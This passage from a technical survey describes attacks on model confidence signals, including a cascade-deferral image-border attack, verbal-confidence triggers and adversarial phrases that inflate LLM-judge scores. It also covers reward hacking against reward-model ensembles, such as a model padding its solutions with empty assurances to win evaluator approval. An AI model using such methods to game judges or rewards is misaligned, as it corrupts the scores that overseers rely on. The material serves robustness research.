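- *Answer probability* is the probability of the token that gives the answer, such as the letter "B" in a multiple-choice test.
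- *Inverse perplexity* covers the whole response. It is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>1/*N*</sup>.
- *Sample agreement* is the similarity between several responses to the same question, each generated with some randomness.
- *Stated confidence* is the model's own written figure.

The first two need the token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold. Sample agreement needs only text, but the owner has to run the model several times. Stated confidence takes the least compute and works with any model.

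### Making a cheap model look unsure

A *cascade* saves money by sending every question to a small model first. If the small model's confidence is below a threshold, the cascade defers the question to a larger, more expensive model. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who wants the large model's answers at the provider's expense. The user attaches a picture with a patterned border to each question to lower the small model's confidence. The attack aims to cause needless deferrals.

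The border is 16 pixels wide on a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, so it covers about 14% of the area. The attacker designs it once and can then put it around any picture. This requires access to the small model's token probabilities, or to those of a similar model, but not knowledge of the cascade's confidence signal or threshold. The design has three steps:

1. Run the small model on ordinary pictures and record its response and the distribution for each token.
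2. Flatten each distribution by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by a "temperature" of 3 or 4. The tokens keep their ranking but the gaps between them shrink. At a temperature of 3, two options with probabilities of 95% and 5% become 73% and 27%.
3. Adjust the border until the model's distributions for bordered pictures are as close as possible to the flattened ones.

The table shows the average confidence on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, for small models from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family.

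| Confidence signal | Gemma: no attack | Gemma: attack | Qwen: no attack | Qwen: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Sample agreement | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Answer probability fell the furthest, but the size of a fall doesn't show which signal is easiest to attack, because the provider sets a separate threshold for each signal so that each defers the same share of ordinary questions. If nearly all ordinary questions have an inverse perplexity above 0.75, a fall to 0.49 is enough to defer a question, just as a fall to 0.04 is enough for a signal with a threshold of 0.4. At most threshold settings, the attack sent close to 100% of questions to the large model under all three signals, so the results can't be used to rank them.

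How far the signals fall depends partly on how they are calculated. Inverse perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, which reduces the effect of a change in any one. In a response of 20 tokens, a fall in the answer probability from 0.87 to 0.04 would by itself lower inverse perplexity only from 0.86 to about 0.74, so the border probably made the model less sure of its explanation too. The agreement score compares five responses, including each with itself, so it can't fall below 0.2. Without these self-comparisons, Gemma's agreement fell from about 0.44 to 0.13, a fall of 71% instead of 45%.

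An answer probability of 0.04 is also strangely low for a question with four options. The model writes its most probable token, which would have a probability of at least 0.25 if only the four letters were possible. Most of the probability must have gone to tokens that aren't valid answers. A provider could rescale the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 1, which would make the fall smaller. This probably wouldn't stop the attack, because flattening also narrows the gaps between the letters.

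A weaker attack would give a better comparison of the signals. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried a border only 4 pixels wide on MMBench, another set of questions about pictures, with thresholds that normally defer 10% of questions. The cascade answered 74% correctly without an attack. With the narrow border, it answered 89% correctly when the gate used answer probability, 87% with sample agreement and 85% with inverse perplexity. The difference between 89% and 85% is only four of the test's 117 questions, so it is only weak evidence that inverse perplexity is slightly harder to attack.

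The full-width border raised accuracy from 74% to 90% on MMBench and from 40% to 55% on MMMU, because the large model, which also sees the border, could still answer. Keeping the ranking of the tokens seems to matter for this gain. When the attackers instead pushed the small model towards giving every token the same probability, accuracy on MMBench was 73%, slightly lower than with no attack.

A border designed on MMBench pictures also worked almost perfectly on two other sets of questions. Compressing the pictures helped more than adding noise or reducing the number of colours, but none of the three restored normal behaviour. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to longer answers. Commercial routers are a different target because they choose a model before any model has answered.

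The experiments tested only attacks that lower confidence. An adversary who wanted wrong answers to pass would have to raise the small model's confidence, perhaps with a temperature below 1 in the second step.

### Confidence stated in words

In the image classifiers, the top probability had to fall before the label could change. A language model generates its stated confidence as text, so its answer can change while the stated confidence stays at, for example, 90%.

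In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how far an attacker could lower the confidence that a model states. The attacker sees only the model's text and can change one of three things: the user's question, the system prompt (the general instructions that precede the question), or a worked example that shows the model how to answer. Some attacks replace words with synonyms or add typos, and keep the changes that lower the stated confidence. Others search for a *trigger*, a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt.

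The main tests ran two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, on 200 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives averages for two of the attacks on the user's question.

| Result | Synonyms for the most influential words | Random substitutions, swaps and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in stated confidence | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29% | 43% |
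| Average fall on those questions | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
| Correct answers that changed | 22% | 42% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 35% | 74% |

Random changes to the system prompt lowered confidence by 11.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 points for the same kind of change to the worked example. These averages cover only the two ways of asking for confidence that had been most resistant, so they probably understate the difference.

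The answers were much less stable than the confidence figures. This is more dangerous for a gate than the reverse, because a model that has switched from a right answer to a wrong one may still state a confidence above the threshold. Attacks that targeted only the answer reduced the models' accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. Stated confidence resists attack here largely because it hardly responds to anything. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most influential, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone.

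Prompts that produced lower confidence were easier to attack. When Obadinma and Zhu asked the models to state their confidence in each reasoning step as well as the final answer, overall confidence usually started lower. The synonym attack then reduced it by 7 to 17 points, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a percentage, its average confidence started at 94% or more and fell by less than one point. Designers who get a model to express more doubt may therefore make its confidence easier to manipulate.

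The largest average drop in confidence from a trigger was 29.5 points, on Llama-3-8B. Twenty random words about uncertainty lowered confidence by only 1.3 points in the same test, so the search for a good trigger clearly mattered. It mattered much less on GPT-3.5, where the same type of trigger lowered confidence by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for random words and 6.7 for a more natural-sounding type of trigger.

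Some attacks changed 100% of the originally correct answers, but this figure can be misleading. In the test with the 29.5-point fall, the trigger changed every correct answer, but the random words had already changed 82% of them. In one of the tests with typing errors, the rates for all four attacks are multiples of one-seventh, so the 100% may come from as few as seven correct answers.

The defences helped little and sometimes did harm. One defence paraphrases the prompt before the model sees it. When the prompts contained triggers, this left Llama-3-8B's confidence up to 34.5 points below its original level, although triggers of this type alone had lowered the model's average confidence by at most 13.6 points. Another defence, which changes the prompt at random, also altered the confidence on most prompts, including those without a trigger. Two filters for suspicious prompts missed most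 of the successful attacks.

The models tested (Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) all date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may react differently. A smaller test on the strongest models in the study, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, found average falls of 4 to 7 points, so greater capability had not removed the problem by then.

The experiments again covered only attacks that lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that raise it to have less room, because the models are already so confident. But this also means that a gate that accepts answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% would let many wrong answers through without any attack. Directly telling the models to be more or less confident is much simpler than searching for synonyms, and it produced very large shifts. Anyone who can put instructions into the prompt can therefore influence the stated confidence that the gate relies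 on.

### How a judge produces a distribution over scores

Developers also use language models as *judges*, which score the work of other models or of people. The prompt contains a piece of text and asks for a score, for example from 1 to 5. At the point where the judge writes the score, it assigns a probability to each possible token. If *P*(*k*) is the probability of score *k*, rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid scores add up to one, the mean score is

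$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k).$$

If a judge always chooses the most probable token, the score it writes is the mode of its distribution over scores. A judge that answers only yes or no also has a distribution. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that the written verdict reduces the probability of "yes" to a single bit and discards most of the information needed for ranking.

The owner needs the token probabilities to calculate a mean. One commercial service covered in *Auditing the Judge* provides only the 20 most probable tokens at each point. This is enough for a scale from 1 to 5, but could leave out many scores on a scale from 1 to 100.

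Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared ways of summarising the distribution. They gave four judges pairs of responses and checked whether each judge's scores favoured the response that people had chosen as better. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows results for two of the judges, which scored each response separately, on a scale from 1 to 9, without first writing out their reasoning.

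| Summary of the score distribution | GPT-4o: correct choices | Llama-3.1-8B: correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| 1% quantile | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole score | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean with a penalty for downside risk | 88.4% | 79.9% |

The penalty in the last row is the root-mean-square shortfall below the mean, so a response loses points if the judge assigns much probability to low scores.

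Nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode came from breaking ties. With GPT-4o, the two responses had the same mode in 17% of pairs, and a tie counted as half a correct choice. Using the mean gave the correct choice in 72% of these tied pairs. That adds 17% × (72% − 50%), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total advantage of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Using the mean may help less in a gate, which usually compares one score with a threshold and has no ties to break. It still allows a finer choice of threshold, because a mode on this scale can take only nine values.

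Asking the judge to reason before scoring narrowed the distribution over scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039. The judge writes its score after following one line of reasoning, so the distribution no longer reflects other lines it might have followed. The mean is then close to the mode, and in most tests that used mean scores, the judges were less accurate with reasoning than without it. An owner may have to run a reasoning judge several times and compare the scores to find out how uncertain it is.

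Other work also supports using the mean on clean data. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored responses on a finer scale, and the mean of its distribution replaced the single written score. The share of pairs in which the scores contradicted the judge's own direct comparison fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. The change of scale may account for some of this improvement. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better than single written scores, but that no range of scores was reliably best across judges and datasets.

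### Scoring scales and distorted judges

The choice of scale can change a gate's decisions even if nobody attacks the judge. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on the same criteria using thirteen different scales, then converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. When the scale changed from 0–5 to one of the other twelve, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of this movement could be ordinary variation between runs.

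The upper end of the scale mattered most. On the 0–5 scale, the judge gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. In a separate test with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it preferred the round number to the maximum. A 7.0 converts to 80 out of 100, so a gate that requires 90 would pass most responses scored on the 0–5 scale but reject most scored on the 6.2–7.2 scale.

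Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response reduced the problem. The share of scores that differed from the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics questions, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests. An owner who changes the scale therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the prompt explains what the maximum means.

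Stronger judges generally gave steadier scores. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores changed by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. However, the small Qwen3-8B was steadier than GPT-5-mini.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) compared ways to combine the scores of ten judges, each of which scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They tested a plain average against formulas learned from examples of preferences. They then distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them too generous or moving them towards the middle of the scale. The plain average lost up to 40% of its *R*², the share of the variation in preferences that it explains, while the learned formulas stayed fairly stable.

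This is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. Adding a constant to a judge's scores lowers *R*² but doesn't change how the responses rank, so a gate's owner could correct for it by moving the threshold. The distortions also preserved each judge's own ranking, which an adversary who controlled a judge would have no reason to do.

Unlike a plain average, the learned formulas need training data, which an adversary can also corrupt. When half of the simulated raters who supplied the preferences had a systematic bias, the formulas' *R*² fell from about 0.58 to below 0.40.

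### A small shift on a five-point scale

Accuracy on clean data doesn't measure how easily an adversary can move a score. Suppose a judge reads a piece of text and assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0.10 and 0.40 to the scores 1 to 5. An adversary then changes a few words, which moves 0.03 of the probability from score 1 to score 5.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 | 5 |
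| Median | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 2.95 | 3.07 |
| Mean with a penalty for downside risk | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| 1% quantile | 1 | 1 |

The mode jumps from the bottom of the scale to the top because the two most probable scores had nearly equal probabilities. The median jumps because exactly half of the probability was on scores 1 and 2. The mean moves by only 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, which is the most that shifting 0.03 of the probability can move it on this scale.

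The smaller shift in the mean protects a gate only at some thresholds. If the gate passes texts that score at least 3, the shift changes the decision whether the gate uses the mean, the mode or the median. With a threshold of 3.5, a gate that uses the mean still rejects the text.

The advantage of the mean also depends on the judge's probability being split between scores. Suppose the judge gives a second text probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for scores 1 to 5, so it rates the text as probably bad. The next table shows how much probability an adversary must move from lower scores to score 5 to make each text pass. For the mode, median and quantile, the adversary must move slightly more than the amount shown.

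| Summary the gate uses | Divided judge, threshold 3.5 | Fairly sure judge, threshold 3.5 | Fairly sure judge, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.025 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Median | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 1% quantile | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

For the second text, the mean is the easiest of the four to push past the threshold of 2. A little probability on score 5 raises the mean a lot, while the mode stays at 1 until score 5 becomes the most probable. Similarly, in the gates that combined the scores of 21 models, the mean could be better or worse than the median depending on how much the models agreed.

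The 1% quantile is the hardest to raise in all three cases, because the adversary has to remove almost all the probability from the low scores. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, it was also slightly more accurate than the mode for both judges. But an adversary who wants a good text to fail needs to put only 1% of the probability on score 1. The 1% quantile could suit an owner who mainly fears approving bad texts and can review the good ones that get rejected.

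The adversary's real limit is how much it can change the text, not how much probability it must move. Moving the first 0.03 from score 1 to score 5 in the divided case requires changing the difference between the two scores' logits by only about 0.14, while moving 0.39 in the other case requires a change of about 3.7. Most of the easy targets are therefore texts on which the judge is already divided, and an owner would need to know how common these are among real bad texts before choosing a summary. The thresholds would also need to give equal error rates on unmanipulated texts.

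### Mean and mode under attack

No study appears to have attacked a single judge and compared the mean and the mode of the same score distribution. An early paper, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024), comes closest. It found that adding a short phrase to a text could push judges towards the maximum score whatever the text's quality. It used mean scores for the open models but the score GPT-3.5 wrote directly, because GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities. Any difference between the open models and GPT-3.5 could therefore come from the scoring method or from the model itself.

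*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) also covers both types of score, in judges that assess pictures. Some of its judges use the probability of the answer "Yes", and others are prompted to give an assessment. The two groups receive different questions, so a difference in robustness between them wouldn't isolate the effect of the type of score.

A judge's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing it under attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) applied 15 types of attack to a range of judges and found no consistent advantage for stronger or reasoning models. So although stronger judges are steadier when the scoring scale changes, they may not resist attacks any better.

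Going by the arithmetic, the mean would often hold up better than the mode against small changes when a judge splits its probability between scores. If an attack put nearly all the probability on the top score, it would make no difference which of the two was used.

The mean may also help the adversary find an attack. Raina and colleagues built their phrase one word at a time, each time adding the word that raised the average score the most. The adversary can see which words help because almost every word changes the mean slightly, whereas most trial words would leave the mode unchanged. An owner can use the mean and still hide these changes by revealing only whether a text passed. That would not have stopped this attack, because Raina and colleagues found their phrase on a small open model and then used it against the others.

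## Experiments with reward models: averages, minimums and penalties for uncertainty

The attackers in the experiments on judges searched for words that would raise a score. Developers do much the same when they train a language model to get high scores from another model. This can go wrong even if nobody intends harm, because the search also finds answers that the scoring model overrates.

The scoring model is usually a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score for how much people would like it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ for which the probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)</sup>). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a lead of one point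 always means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%.

Developers use reward models in two ways. In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes *N* answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. In *reinforcement learning*, training repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the score as the model's answers become less like those it gave before this training.

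*Reward hacking* occurs when optimisation raises the score without improving the answers. The optimisation acts on the behaviour being scored, and the main error to avoid is accepting a bad answer because it has a high score. The attack budget is the amount of optimisation, which researchers often measure by the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-*N* selection, this divergence is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 2.5 for 32 answers, 5.2 for 512 and 8.4 for 12,500.

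*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a common way to study overoptimisation. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement, and smaller reward models are trained on comparisons it has labelled. As optimisation against a small model continues, that model's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then often falls.

### Five scorers and three answers

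A natural defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, each with five scores. The last row is a formula from 2026 that links several of the rules.

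| Rule | Answer A: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Answer B: 5, 5, 5, 5, −5 | Answer C: 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Minimum | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | −5 | 1 |
| −β log E[exp(−*r*/β)] with β = 1 | 2 | −3.4 | 2.2 |

The mean and the median rank B above A, and the other four rules rank A above B. B is the better answer if the fifth scorer, which gave the lone score of −5, is faulty or corrupted, but A is better if that scorer is the only one to detect a serious flaw.

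Suppose B's true quality is either 5 or −5, and *p* is the probability that the majority is right. B's expected quality is then 10*p* − 5, which exceeds A's 2 only if *p* is above 70%. Using the median is equivalent to assuming that *p* is 100%, and using the minimum is equivalent to assuming that it is 0%. The mean corresponds to *p* = 80%, because it weights all five scorers equally and four of them form the majority.

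This probability depends on where the answer came from. Suppose each scorer independently gives a low score to 5% of good answers and a high score to 20% of flawed ones. If 10% of answers are flawed, an answer with four high scores and one low score is good 99.7% of the time. Now suppose training has produced a flaw that fools each scorer 80% of the time, and half of the answers contain it. An answer with the same scores is then good only 33% of the time. A rule that works well on ordinary answers can therefore fail after heavy optimisation.

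Answer C shows a drawback of penalising spread. Every scorer rates C at least as high as A, yet C ranks below A under both penalties. Each extra point from the fifth scorer raises C's mean by 0.2 but its standard deviation by 0.4, so under a penalty of one standard deviation, a higher score from that scorer lowers C's penalised score.

The minimum also requires all the scorers to use the same zero point, which comparisons between answers do not determine. Subtracting 8 from the first scorer's scores for A and B changes neither that scorer's preference nor how the mean ranks the two answers. But A's minimum is now −6 and B's is −5, so the minimum ranks B higher. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each reward model to keep the sum of its scores for each pair of answers close to zero.

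### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the formula in the table from an imagined adversary. The scores have a distribution *p*, and the adversary can replace it with a worse distribution *Q*. The further *Q* is from *p*, the more the adversary pays:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

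The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each score by *e*<sup>−*r*/β</sup> and rescaling the results to add up to one, which shifts weight to low scores. If β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps it almost unchanged, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a multiplier λ of 1/(2β).

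Five scores rarely look like a normal distribution, and for answer B the two versions soon diverge:

| β | Exact formula for B | Mean minus variance/(2β) for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −3.4 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −4.8 | −77 |

Under the exact formula, B ranks above A only if β is greater than about 9.6. With the variance penalty, the combined score falls below the lowest individual score once β is less than 1. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem with ten scorers, two of which flag a suspicious answer. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. Their reasons are that the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and that the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five scorers.

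The exact formula protects much better against false high scores than against false low ones. If all five scorers agree on an answer, an attacker who controls one of them can raise the result by at most β log(5/4), or about 0.22β, however high the false score is. The same attacker can lower the result without limit and so block any good answer, just as they could if the rule used the minimum score.

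The formula doesn't determine how pessimistic to be. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the strength of the KL penalty as β, though they allow the two to differ. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in some of their training runs, which would imply a variance multiplier of 50, but a multiplier of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-N tests.

### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste and colleagues tested their rules with five reward models of 44 million parameters each and a gold model of 7 billion. In some tests they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. As the number of answers grew, the gold score never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, but with the mean it eventually fell when the labels were noisy. The final gold scores for all three rules were higher than the average for single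 reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, using the minimum of several models' rewards or penalizing the variance between them reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

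The five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied models would help. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, fine-tuning five from each of five separate pretraining runs. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet on two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

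Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from the same run, and both did better than single models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

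The two studies reached different conclusions about the minimum, which Eisenstein and colleagues found worse than the other rules. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar, since it uses only the lowest score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ensembles in which the minimum did well also had five members, and those members were probably more alike. The studies also used different tasks and different substitutes for human judgement.

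### Penalties in best-of-N selection

A penalty for uncertainty doesn't require an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how unusual each answer looked to a single reward model:

1. They sampled ordinary answers to school mathematics questions from the language model.
2. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of these answers.
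3. For each new answer, they subtracted a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward. The error tends to be large for answers unlike those in training.

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, generated up to 512 answers per question, and one was selected. The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512. GSM8K contains school mathematics questions, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

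| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the harm from choosing among more answers. But on the two harder tests, the best method ignored the reward and chose the most typical answer, so using the reward model evidently made the choices worse there. The penalty may have helped more by favoring typical answers than by measuring the reward's uncertainty.

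Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Such a penalty could also reject a good answer for being unusual. School mathematics is a poor test of that risk because good solutions look much alike.

A larger version of the network predicted the internal representations with about half the error, but this did not improve the penalty. Accuracy at 512 answers was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the smaller versions. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger network also learned to predict unusual answers well, so its errors no longer identified them.

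*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared several rules for choosing among the same answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K questions, and five scoring models rated them. The paper reports that 44 of the questions had at least one correct answer. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 questions, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the best single scorer for nine. A difference of one question is too small to show whether pessimism helps. Averaged over all possible combinations of the scorers, using five instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, so in this test having several scorers mattered more than how their scores were combined.

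### Penalties during training

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the language model changes in response to the penalised score. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation. They used it to train a language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared the results with those from single reward models and ensembles of five. They measured the language model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4o-mini judged its answers better than GPT-4o's. The win rate was 14.6% before training.

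| Reward used in training | Steps until the win rate peaked | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' model with its penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 40% but hardly changed its height. The penalised model had a clearly higher peak, but its advantage in steps over the ensembles is less certain, because every figure in that column is a multiple of 64 and the gap may be only one evaluation. With a penalty multiplier of zero, the model did about as well as an ordinary one. A multiplier of 10 gave the results in the table, and 50 prevented stable learning.

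The uncertainty measure here is the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other recent answers, which worked better as a penalty than the standard deviation. If all the distributions have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 for two answers with equal means, but only 0.14 when the means are four points apart. With a multiplier of 10, an answer that scores the same as the rest loses 10 points, while one that scores four points above all the others loses only 1.4. Overrated answers also score far above the rest, so the penalty may miss them unless the reward model gives them a larger standard deviation.

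The largest reported reduction in reward hacking, up to 93.6% in a comparison with nine other methods, comes from small grid worlds, a much simpler setting. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gave a reward less weight when several value estimates or simulated human raters disagreed. The method assumes that the reward's expected error is limited by a function that rises with the measured uncertainty. If this holds, low uncertainty guarantees a small expected error. The main objection to such penalties is that optimisation may lead to cases where the assumption fails.

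Other kinds of caution can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied models that first learn from a fixed set of data and then continue learning from their own new answers. In these experiments, keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage led to more reward hacking, although developers often assume that it makes the second stage safer.

### Errors that all the scorers share

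When the score includes a penalty for disagreement, greater agreement among the scorers can raise an answer's score without the answer being any better. Suppose optimisation changes answer B until the fifth scorer also gives it 5, without fixing the flaw. All six rules in the first table then give it 5. This optimisation exploits errors in the scores themselves, whereas the traders exploit what value at risk leaves out.

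How likely this is depends on how the scorers' errors are related. Suppose each of five scorers overrates a random 1% of bad answers, independently of the others, and a search covers 12,500 bad answers. The search will almost certainly find some that any given scorer overrates. It has about a 12% chance of finding one that at least three scorers overrate, which is enough to make the median too high, and about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one that all five overrate, which is needed to make the minimum too high. But if one bad answer in 10,000 has a flaw that no scorer detects, the search has a 71% chance of finding such an answer, and no rule for combining the scores will help.

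Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of scorers. If *J* scorers have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent scorers:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Five scorers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. In one test, four real scorers were equivalent to about 1.5. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) finds the same limit on the benefit of adding models to a weighted pool. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. If the scorers' errors cancel out on average, training against a growing ensemble approaches the best achievable result, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* scorers. If the scorers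 share a bias, it instead approaches the result that is best according to the biased score.

Disagreement between scorers can't reveal an error they all share. If all five overrate an answer by three points, their scores are the same as if the answer were three points better and they had rated it correctly. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that, without further assumptions, no calculation from the scores alone can separate the two cases, so the owner needs evidence from outside the ensemble.

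Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that an ensemble failed during training because its members shared errors. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times.

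They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging logarithms already gives low scores extra weight, so this failure is stronger evidence against ensembles than the failure of an ordinary average would be. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.16. A single very low score would therefore have greatly reduced a solution's reward.

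The objection is weaker for best-of-N selection, because the language model doesn't learn from the penalised score. That may be why Coste and colleagues saw no decline with the minimum or the variance penalty, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. The attacks on image classifiers deliberately reduced uncertainty, but none of these experiments trained a model specifically to reduce a reward model's uncertainty, so penalties may fail more easily than these results suggest.

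One response is to look for reward models' errors before optimising against them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, then adds these answers to the reward model's training data. This can correct errors that only one of the two models makes, but the search does not target errors that both make.

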